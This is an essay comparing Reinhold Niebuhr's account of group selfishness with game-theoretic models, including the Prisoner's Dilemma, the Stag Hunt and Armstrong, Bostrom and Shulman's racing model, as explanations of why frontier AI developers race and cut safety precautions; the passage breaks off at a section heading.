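# Why AI developers race: Niebuhr's account of group selfishness compared with game-theoretic models

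## Two explanations of the same race

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warn that AI could escape human control, or help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also direct its development and try to keep their companies ahead. Both observers and participants call this competition a race.

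The developers' usual reason for building AI is that someone else would build it anyway, and would build it worse. In May 2015 Sam Altman, soon to be a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through the lawsuit between the two men and OpenAI's own posts. Anthropic began with similar doubts. Its founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, and that "we aren't confident it will go well". *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the decision to build a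 potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

The arguments in Altman's email and behind Anthropic's bet are both conditional, and both require a rival who would do worse. For Altman in 2015, that rival was Google. For Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, authoritarian states are rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI may simply place it in their hands, while building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that the danger depends on who builds the systems and how, so a careful builder can lower it by taking part. He still holds that stopping would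 be "both infeasible and undesirable".

The tension is plainest in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also explained that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He doubts that the research community should collectively choose to accelerate the research greatly, but thinks the current path leads there. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the day the essay came out OpenAI also reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Axios (2026) summarised the general mood in the headline *Labs are begging for someone to slow the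 AI race*.

One explanation assumes the developers mean what they say and attributes such conduct to their situation. In an incentive model, actors choose what is best for them given the payoffs, their beliefs and what rivals do. A company that spends an extra half-year on testing may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. So each company trims its precautions a little and responds to the other's cuts with more of its own, which produces a race to the bottom on safety. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes the general form, in which agents act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants. This explanation does not require anyone to be greedy or deluded. Amodei offers a version of it when he blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, and one of his critics, Karpf (2026),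 fully agrees with him on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

The other explanation, Reinhold Niebuhr's, is about how groups behave. He held that a group is more selfish than its members are in their personal relations, which he called collective egoism, and that groups are good at hiding this from themselves. Through self-deception, people come to believe what suits them or their group, without deliberately lying. On this view, the claim that a worse actor would otherwise build AI needs explaining as much as the race does, because a group that wanted to build AI would find the claim easy to believe. The claim may still be true, as convenient beliefs often are. Karpf makes a similar objection to Amodei, without mentioning Niebuhr, arguing that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

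### Niebuhr and Christian realism

Niebuhr (1892–1971) was an American Protestant theologian and, for several decades, one of the country's best-known public intellectuals. From 1915 to 1928 he was pastor of a German-American church in Detroit, which grew from 66 members to nearly 700 as the car industry drew people to the city. He attacked Henry Ford's treatment of his workers and let union organisers use his pulpit. After visiting a car factory, he wrote in his diary about the heat and the weariness of the men in the foundry. He criticised the customers, including himself, for wanting what the factory made without being sensitive enough to care how the work harmed the people who did it.

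In 1928 Niebuhr moved to Union Theological Seminary in New York, where he taught until 1960. During the 1930s he gave up most of the liberal theology and pacifism of his early career, and *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) dates from this turn. According to Christian realism, the school of political theology that formed around him, self-interest and pride will always limit politics, but people are still free and commanded to love their neighbours, so these limits don't excuse them from trying. Niebuhr thought pride was more dangerous in people who felt good about their deeds than in criminals. He also thought dangerous rivals could be real, and after 1945 he supported American efforts to confront the Soviet Union. His theology therefore doesn't yield a simple instruction to drop out of the race.

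### Players, payoffs and two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice, in this case a company or a state. A payoff is a number that shows how good an outcome is for a player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome can still be bad for every player.

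Two developers, A and B, can each take care, which means testing thoroughly and releasing late, or rush. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, rushing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

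| Prisoner's Dilemma | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to rush, which gives them 1 each, when both taking care would give them 3 each. Knowing that B is trustworthy would not change A's choice, because A's best reply to a careful B is still to rush.

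In a Stag Hunt, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, so the outcome depends on trust. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by taking care if B takes care (4 against 3), and by rushing if B rushes (2 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both take care and one in which both rush. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care is then worth 4*q* to A on average, and rushing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A does better by taking care only when *q* is above two-thirds. Two developers who both want the careful outcome will therefore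 both rush if each sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will take care.

It matters which of these games AI developers are playing, but their public statements do not settle it. In both tables each side prefers joint care to joint rushing, so a chief executive in either game could sincerely ask the whole industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes Altman and Musk backing Amodei's call for pacing (holding AI capabilities back so that safety work can keep up) while the big companies go on investing heavily in stronger systems. That behavior also fits either game. A developer would act differently in the two games only when it felt sure that its rivals had slowed. It would then slow too in a Stag Hunt, but take the lead in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

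Formal work on AI races is compatible with either explanation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The outcome depends on the gap between the rivals, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions both players race, while under others both would rather pause but fear betrayal. The first case seems to resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second a Stag Hunt, though this is an inference from the column's description.

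### How to compare the accounts

Few writers have compared Niebuhr's account with game theory as explanations of the AI race. One related work is an abstract for a paper at the American Academy of Religion, an association of scholars of religion. It treats nuclear weapons and AI as two arms races and recommends Niebuhr's realism as an ethical framework for both. It covers his view of sin, his case for a balance of power, and the criticism that he discourages political progress. But it is about how people should respond to the danger, and it does not test Niebuhr's explanation of the race against a model based on incentives. Most of the comparison therefore has to be inferred from two literatures that developed separately.

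The two accounts may predict different conduct, for example when a developer has no serious rivals left. A simple incentive model predicts that the developer would slow down, because nobody could overtake it. Niebuhr believed that established power is especially prone to self-righteousness, which suggests that the developer would also lose the last check on its good opinion of itself. More often, both accounts predict that companies will issue warnings and keep building, but for different reasons. In those cases, one cannot choose between the accounts from conduct alone and has to test their other implications, such as how a company reacts to evidence that its rival is more careful than it had supposed.

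One account may also explain what the other takes as given. An incentive model starts from payoffs and beliefs, usually including some version of "they would be worse". This belief is widespread outside the companies too. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* summarises an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that criticism of AI work mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first". A modeller can enter the belief as a number and work out what follows. Niebuhr's theory addresses where the belief comes from, and why two developers who each hold it about the other don't seem to notice that at least one of them must be wrong. But his theory has no payoff table, so it can't be used to calculate how much trust, or how large a penalty, would be enough to change what the groups do.

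It helps to distinguish the two accounts by asking what would change if motives improved and incentives stayed the same, and what would change in the reverse case. Game theorists usually count everything a player cares about in its payoff, including any concern for others, so this test requires separating motives from payoffs. Here, the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma table are what each company gets for itself, and a company's motive is the weight *w* that it gives to the other's result. If B takes care, A values taking care at 3 + 3*w* and rushing at 4. If B rushes, A values taking care at 4*w* and rushing at 1 + *w*. In both cases, A prefers to take care once *w* exceeds one-third. This race would therefore end if motives improved moderately and incentives stayed the same, or if whoever rushed were fined more than 1 and motives stayed the same.

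That result overstates how much good motives help, because it assumes that A has goodwill towards B. The developers say their concern is for humanity, and they have a low opinion of their rivals. A developer that cares more about humanity but still believes its rival is careless has more reason to hurry. In an incentive model, motives can improve while this belief stays the same, and the race continues. But if Niebuhr is right that interest shapes such beliefs, a group with truly better motives would also judge its rival more fairly, and so would hurry less.

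Real cases only approximate the test. Amodei describes something like its second half, a change of incentives. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out why. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Their motives need not have changed. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and his company benefits from a reputation for responsibility.

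OpenAI's founding comes closer to the first half. Its founders set it up as a non-profit with no obligation to produce financial returns, and Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be "uncorrelated to what they build", but their competitors' incentives did not change. On launch day in December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that a $100,000 raise went through the next day. By February Musk was writing that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

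A game theorist can read this as a case where the founders had better motives but behaved as usual because the contest had not changed. A follower of Niebuhr would doubt that their motives had improved so much, and would point to Musk's launch-day message telling staff they were outgunned but had "right on our side". The founders had removed much of the profit motive from their project but still wanted to get there before DeepMind. Testing the two explanations against each other would require a group that had also given up the wish to get there first.

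## How Niebuhr explains the selfishness of groups

Niebuhr thought groups would find it much harder than individuals to give up the wish to come first. He wrote *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, published in 1932 during the Depression, to argue this against two groups of optimists. Liberal ministers hoped religion would soften the conflict between owners and workers. Social scientists, including the philosopher John Dewey, hoped education would help, because they thought the problem was that the study of society had fallen behind physics and engineering. Niebuhr replied that owners resisted change because they gained from existing arrangements, and would keep gaining from them however much social science they learned.

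### Why groups behave worse than their members

In the introduction, Niebuhr says that people are born with some sympathy for others, which a good upbringing can widen. Reason gives them a sense of justice, so they can sometimes judge a dispute fairly even when their own interests are at stake. He argues that all of this is harder for groups, and perhaps impossible. Groups are less able to use reason to guide and check their impulses, to understand what others need, and to see themselves as an outsider would, which he called self-transcendence. The result is collective egoism. Niebuhr was comparing a group's conduct with how its members treat their family, friends and neighbours, so a manager who is kind at home and ruthless at work fits the theory.

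In his chapter on nations, Niebuhr explains why groups find it so hard to be fair. People feel sympathy when they see a need, but a nation knows other peoples only indirectly. Fairness also requires self-criticism, which a nation's members easily mistake for dangerous disunity, and which its ruling class has its own reasons to discourage. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr added that a nation has a government to decide and act for it, but no equally stable institution for examining itself. Self-examination is left to a shifting "prophetic minority". After the Second World War, Niebuhr belonged to such a minority, a commission of American theologians who declared that their country had "sinned grievously" by using the atomic bomb. A company may have the same imbalance, since its chief executive can commit everyone to a product while criticism is left to a few employees, who may leave.

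Niebuhr also held that members' selfish impulses add up, so that their egoism has a stronger effect when they unite in a common impulse than when each acts on it separately. That alone would not make a group worse than its members, though, because their generosity ought to add up too. The argument seems to need another premise, that members' selfish interests are aligned while their sympathies differ. Every employee who owns shares in a company gains when its value rises. But one may worry about its customers, another about the people who live near its data centre and another about a friend at a rival firm, and no single policy serves all these concerns.

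Niebuhr argued that the unselfishness of individuals feeds the selfishness of nations. PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire* quotes his summary: "Patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism." Loyalty to a nation is a high form of altruism compared with caring only about oneself or one's family, so it attracts people's best impulses, often so strongly that they stop judging what the nation does. Their devotion gives the government its power, which it can use without much restraint because they don't criticize it. Niebuhr thought patriotism also contains some selfishness, since a man who cannot satisfy his own wish for power and prestige can enjoy his country's instead.

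A calculation, which is not Niebuhr's, shows how unselfishness can have this effect. Suppose a project would harm an employee by 10 through lost sleep and family life, benefit each of her 99 colleagues by 1, and harm outsiders by 150 in total. If she cares only about herself, she refuses, because she loses 10. If she cares about everyone equally, she also refuses, because 99 − 150 − 10 is −61. But suppose she gives a colleague's gain half the weight of her own and an outsider's loss a quarter. The project is now worth 49.5 − 37.5 − 10, or 2, so she works on it. Her concern for her colleagues leaves outsiders worse off than if she cared only about herself.

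This loyalty needs a moral reason, because people will not usually sacrifice much for a group that openly seeks only its own advantage. Niebuhr therefore thought hypocrisy was perhaps the most significant moral trait of nations. He took many of his examples from the Spanish-American War of 1898. The United States went to war to free Cuba but also annexed the Philippines, which President William McKinley explained as a duty to the Filipinos. Niebuhr thought the government was being hypocritical and the intellectuals who supported it were deceiving themselves.

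Niebuhr thought privileged classes need such arguments even more, since they have to explain why they should have more than other people. They use their intelligence to find proofs that everyone benefits from their privileges. They often describe the privileges as a fair reward for special services. They may also deny other people an education and then cite the lack of it as evidence that those people are unfit to rule. Niebuhr thought they did this partly consciously and partly without knowing it.

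When Niebuhr was in Detroit, he saw Henry Ford give humanitarian reasons for policies that, in Niebuhr's view, made workers into cogs and Ford very rich, as Patterson recounts in *The Making of a Christian Realist*, a chapter of his book on Niebuhr. In his diary, Niebuhr estimated that the changeover to a new model of car had cost Ford's workers at least $50 million in lost wages. He wondered whether Ford was exploiting a gullible public or deceiving himself, and guessed that Ford was "at least as naive as he is shrewd". Niebuhr's theory therefore does not require people to be insincere, so an email showing that an AI company's founder privately believed in its mission would not be evidence against the theory.

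Niebuhr therefore concluded that relations between groups depend at least as much on the power each has as on anyone's judgement of what each needs or deserves. He thought moral appeals had some value, but he expected a dominant group to give up little unless another power opposed it. He based his political remedies on this expectation.

### Anxiety and pride

*Moral Man and Immoral Society* explains less fully why groups want more power than they need. Niebuhr observes there that the will to live turns into a will to power, and he explains how in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*. Patterson's *Man the Sinner* sets out the steps. Human beings are part of nature, so they are weak and will die. They are also free enough to stand back from their situation, foresee its dangers and imagine something much better. They are anxious because they are, as Niebuhr put it, "both limited and limitless".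 He compared them to a sailor climbing a mast, who worries both about falling into the waves below and about reaching the crow's nest above.

Anxiety in this sense is not a sin. It comes before any serious action, and Niebuhr thought people could in principle live with it by trusting God, though few do. Providence's *Reinhold Niebuhr and the First Image* (2021) describes the usual response as restlessness, which produces both people's greatest creative work and their greatest sins. Some people try to escape their freedom by losing themselves in their appetites, which Niebuhr called sensuality. Others deny their limits, which is pride. A proud person treats a particular interest, usually his own, as if it mattered unconditionally.

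Pride of power is the attempt to become secure by controlling other people or things. It takes two forms. Some people feel so strong that they do not notice they are vulnerable, while others are acutely aware of it and seek power as a cure. Niebuhr counted greed as pride of power. *Spiritual Anthropologies and Sustainability*, a textbook chapter, quotes his description in *The Nature and Destiny of Man* of a middle-class culture that hopes for comfort and security "to a degree which is beyond human possibilities". Power does not make people secure, because the desire for security has no natural limit and new power brings new things to lose. Niebuhr remarked that the rich fear poverty more than the poor do, and that people used to public praise are the ones who fear obscurity. He wrote that fear is "at least one strand in the whip of ambition" at every level of greatness.

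Pride of knowledge is the belief that one's own limited view is the final truth. A thinker with this pride finds bias in everyone who came before and cannot imagine that he has the same fault. In pride of virtue, people take their own standards as the measure of right conduct and condemn others for falling short. Patterson reports that Niebuhr thought self-righteous people were guilty of the greatest cruelties in history. Patterson counts a fourth kind, spiritual pride, in which people claim God's authority for their own standards.

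Niebuhr thought a group was more arrogant, hypocritical and self-absorbed than a single person, and more ruthless in pursuing its aims. People can make claims for their nation that they would be embarrassed to make for themselves. Their nation also looks likely to outlive them, which is why Niebuhr described collective pride as a last effort to deny that one's existence is limited and accidental.

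One can infer from Niebuhr's theory how an AI company might show each kind of pride. Its leaders might seek a lead so large that nobody could threaten them. They might also trust their forecasts of the danger more than the evidence allows, and treat their precautions as the standard that rivals fail to meet. Niebuhr's account gives a reason to check such beliefs against evidence from outside the company, but it cannot show that they are false.

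### How Niebuhr later qualified the contrast

The title of *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) suggests good people in bad groups. *Modern Age*, a conservative quarterly, summarizes the book almost that starkly, saying that individuals could barely rise above self-interest and that for groups it was "altogether impossible". Niebuhr was slightly more cautious in the introduction, where he called it more difficult for groups, if not impossible. In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), he softened the contrast further, repeating with approval a young friend's suggestion that a better title would have been *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities*.

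In the revised title, communities are still less moral than their members, but the gap is smaller, so a theory of groups has less to explain. If a company's founders are themselves ambitious and want credit for a great discovery, part of the company's selfishness is their own. An observer would have to know how the company's leaders behaved in their personal dealings before blaming the group for its selfishness.

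### Six predictions

Niebuhr was a preacher and polemicist who did not claim to be a systematic thinker, and he never listed his theory's predictions. The six predictions below are inferred from his books and worded so that evidence could count against them.

1. Groups act more selfishly than their members. When the stakes are comparable, the same people should give outsiders less weight in a group decision than in a personal one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, a player took care once the weight *w* that it gave to the other's result exceeded one-third. People whose *w* is 0.4 in their private lives might form a company that acts on a *w* of 0.2, and so rushes. If *w* turned out to be the same for the company and its members, the prediction would be wrong.

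2. They do so because they reason less well. A group should be worse than its members at understanding what a rival needs or intends, and slower to notice its own faults. An incentive model can accept that groups are more selfish without accepting this explanation. A company faces more competition than a person does in private life, and a nation has no police above it, so each may behave worse while reasoning perfectly well. Evidence that a group judged its rivals accurately and still treated them worse than its members would have done would favour the incentive model.

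3. Members' sacrifice strengthens group selfishness. The more pay, leisure and independent judgement people give up for a group, the more able and willing it should be to pursue its interests at the expense of outsiders. The prediction would fail if the most devoted members were usually the ones who held the group back.

4. Groups believe their own justifications. Members should give the same reasons in private as in public, and should go on believing them when there is nobody to persuade. If a company's leaders privately laughed at their public reasons, they would be lying in the ordinary way, and an incentive model can account for lies that pay.

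5. Gaining power does not end insecurity. A group that pulls ahead should discover new threats and go on seeking power, where a simple incentive model predicts that it will relax as its rivals fall behind. A company that gained a safe lead and then lost interest in extending it would be evidence against Niebuhr.

6. Moral appeal without countervailing power fails. A group should respond to criticism when a law, a union, a rival or a large number of customers stands behind it, and change little when nothing does. Most incentive models agree, so this prediction separates both accounts from the optimists whom Niebuhr was attacking. It does little to separate the two accounts from each other.

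### Can the theory be tested?

Many readers have suspected that a theory based on sin can explain any conduct, and parts of Niebuhr's account seem open to this objection. In Patterson's summary, one group wants power because it is secure and another because it is insecure. Anxiety may lead to pride, to sensuality or to fine creative work. A follower of Niebuhr can call it pride when a company expands and sensuality when its staff lose themselves in parties and comfort.

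The psychologist Carl Rogers challenged Niebuhr's view that people love themselves too much. After thirty years of treating troubled people, Rogers reported that their main problem was too little self-love. They despised themselves, and could love others properly only once they found something lovable in themselves. Patterson suggests that Niebuhr might have replied that this self-contempt was pride in disguise, or that it was sensuality. If self-love and self-contempt both count as evidence for Niebuhr's view, no patient could have disproved it. These replies are Patterson's guesses, and Niebuhr might have taken the evidence more seriously, but his theory would not have required him to.

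Another problem is that an unchanging human nature can't explain why events differ. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who discussed Niebuhr in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), pointed out that if human nature caused the war of 1914, it must also have caused the peace of 1910. Similarly, if the people at every AI company are proud, their pride can't explain why one company delays a dangerous product and another releases it.

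The philosopher Morton White attacked the doctrine in *Original Sin, Natural Law, and Politics* (1956). Niebuhr had conceded that it seems absurd to say people sin inevitably but are still responsible for it. White noted that Niebuhr elsewhere called this "absurd" rather than "seemingly absurd". White's complaint is mainly about blame, but the doctrine has a similar weakness when used to make predictions. Niebuhr insisted that anxiety does not make sin necessary, so an anxious group could behave well or badly without refuting him.

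Niebuhr was confident that the evidence supported him. The National Association of Scholars' *Democracy and Sin* quotes his famous remark that original sin is "the only empirically verifiable doctrine of the Christian faith", which he was quoting with approval from the *Times Literary Supplement*. It is easy to verify the doctrine by collecting examples of selfishness, but examples of generosity would not count as refuting it.

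Niebuhr's best reply is that his claims about groups are comparative. He said that groups are more selfish than their members are in personal life, and an observer can measure both and find that he was wrong. Saying only that groups are selfish would be compatible with almost anything. He also compared groups with each other, and he did not think that universal sin made everyone equally bad. In *The Conflict between Nations and Nations and between Nations and God* (republished in 2021), an essay from soon after the Second World War, he doubted that any nation could be free of a "semi-pagan arrogance", but insisted that the moral distinctions between the Soviet Union and the West were valid.

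This second kind of comparison shows that Niebuhr could condemn one government more than another, but such a moral judgement does not predict how a government will behave. If both nations were arrogant, something other than arrogance must explain why only one was a tyranny. The obvious candidates are laws, elections and rival centres of power, which a theorist of incentives would also name.

Comparing groups with their members works better, and it makes the first three predictions testable. Researchers can give individuals and groups the same choice with the same stakes, as psychologists have done in experiments. They can check how accurately each judges a rival. They can also compare groups whose members sacrifice a lot with groups whose members sacrifice little, although the cause could run the other way, since people may sacrifice more because their group is already in a conflict. Testing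 the sixth prediction requires cases in which critics made similar appeals with and without power behind them.

It is harder to test whether groups believe their own justifications, because a follower of Niebuhr can always treat a sincere denial as more self-deception. Testing this requires evidence that doesn't depend on what members say about themselves, such as whether they act as if the justification were true even when doing so hurts them personally. The prediction about insecurity is the most open to the objection, because Niebuhr allowed that secure and insecure groups both seek power, so finding a secure group that seeks it proves little. A steady pattern of groups that stop seeking power once they become secure would be hard for Niebuhr to explain, but the prediction is testable only if his followers agree in advance that such a pattern would count against it.

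The reply has a drawback: none of the six predictions mentions sin, so an atheist could accept all of them. Patterson notes that prominent policymakers drew on Niebuhr's realism even when they ignored his theology. They could have learned to distrust concentrated power by watching Hitler and Stalin, without any doctrine of human nature. Niebuhr moved partway towards this view in his 1965 book. He wrote that he had made a teaching mistake by calling people's universal self-regard "original sin", because the phrase repelled the modern readers he wanted to persuade. He did not retract the claim that this self-regard was universal.

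The doctrine still adds the claim that group selfishness is permanent. Better education or a different economic system might end it if those were the causes, but Niebuhr traces it to people being mortal and able to imagine the future, which no reform can change. On this view, people who expect a new technology to make them finally secure are repeating an old mistake. No single study could establish that group selfishness is permanent, but the claim gives Niebuhr's followers reason to expect selfishness even from a group that believes itself to be the exception.

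Niebuhr's theory also has a gap, because he wrote almost entirely about the sins of the strong. Patterson points out that he never discussed sloth and gave no attention to indifference, and that Niebuhr's friend John Bennett thought he was too incapable of apathy to find a place for it in his doctrine. The gap matters for the AI race because it involves thousands of employees. An engineer may work on AI because the job is interesting and well paid, and give little thought to the danger or to the company's mission. If most of the staff are like that, the company's power rests less on their loyalty than Niebuhr's account of nations suggests.

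## How rational rivals cut safety

A race can become dangerous even if nobody in it is proud, self-deceived or indifferent. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes such a race with a short mathematical model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a report in 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016. The teams in the model know the rules, reason correctly and gain nothing from a disaster, yet they can still end up taking very few precautions.

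### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which covers its talent, money and other resources. This capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

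The winner's AI works with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The probability of disaster, *p*, is therefore 1 − *s*, and the losers' precautions make no difference. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a successful AI. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At *e* = 0.4, for example, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

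The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning all its precautions. Doing so will rarely change the winner if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being more reckless than the others. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher µ reduces the danger whatever the teams know about each other.

A team still has some reason to be careful, because it has to live with what it builds. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, points out that a winner that had ignored safety would take over a worthless world. Each team therefore weighs its chance of winning against the value of what it would win.

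### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, they all choose the same safety level *s* in a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

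To find *s*, suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut changes the winner only if the team's best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so taking the win from a rival is worth *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*es*/µ. If the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

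In equilibrium, a team's gain from cutting safety slightly equals its loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). At any higher level of safety, each team would gain by cutting a little, and the others would respond by cutting too, until all of them reached this level. If µ is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, even from the full level, so every team chooses *s* = 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team cut its safety by a further 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5, so the team would gain 0.005. But the cut would also make disaster 0.01 more likely whenever that team won. It already wins half the time, so it would lose 0.005, which cancels the gain. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both chose full safety. This resembles the Prisoner's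 Dilemma, except that the teams choose how much to defect.

If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. With five teams, the probability of disaster is still 60 per cent at *e* = 0.5, compared with 80 per cent at *e* = 1. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but a small cut in safety still adds as much to its chance of winning as it would with two teams.

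### When teams know their capabilities

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team has little reason to be careful, because it will rarely win and its precautions matter only if it does. Armstrong and colleagues found that in this case a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the divisor is 1.5, so a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.6 and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins, with a score of 0.3 to 0.1.

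Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the winner might have. If µ is less than *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)). If µ is larger, the probability is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ). In the two-team example, the winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages 0.44 and the risk is 56 per cent.

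When every capability is public, the size of the lead determines the risk. The top team, whose capability exceeds the second team's by Δ, wins and chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety of 0.4. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises this model, also gives the second team's choice, which is 0.2 in this example. The two teams' scores are then equal, so the second team could win by cutting its safety slightly further. But its payoff from winning would be just under 0.2, and it already expects 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, from letting the leader win. If the leader chose any more safety, it would lose the race.

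In the public case, the disaster probability is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is less than *e*. If µ is larger, the probability is that expression plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ). The table applies all these formulas to races with µ = 1.

| Disaster probability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
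| Private information | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Public information | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

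Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information can be harmful. They state in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support a narrower claim. Ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead risks spoiling, by cutting safety, a victory it would have had anyway. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can make the race safer. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, this knowledge reduces the risk of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for low enmity and low µ in their discussion.

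Public information does more harm when capability matters more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 33 per cent if capabilities are private and 42 per cent if they are public. If capabilities are private, a reckless winner must be weak, and all its rivals must be weaker still. If they are public, the top two teams only have to be close in capability, which is more likely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues criticise the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Because research involves luck, they gave the weaker side some chance of winning and varied the race's "decisiveness", or how much a small lead improves the odds. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's odds less, so rivals who know they are close have less reason to do it.

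The Cold War illustrates the effects of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that ignorance of a rival's weakness can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the figures measure how many missiles each side built, not how carefully it built them. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model by Fudenberg and Koh also implies that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

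### Why a little enmity can still be dangerous

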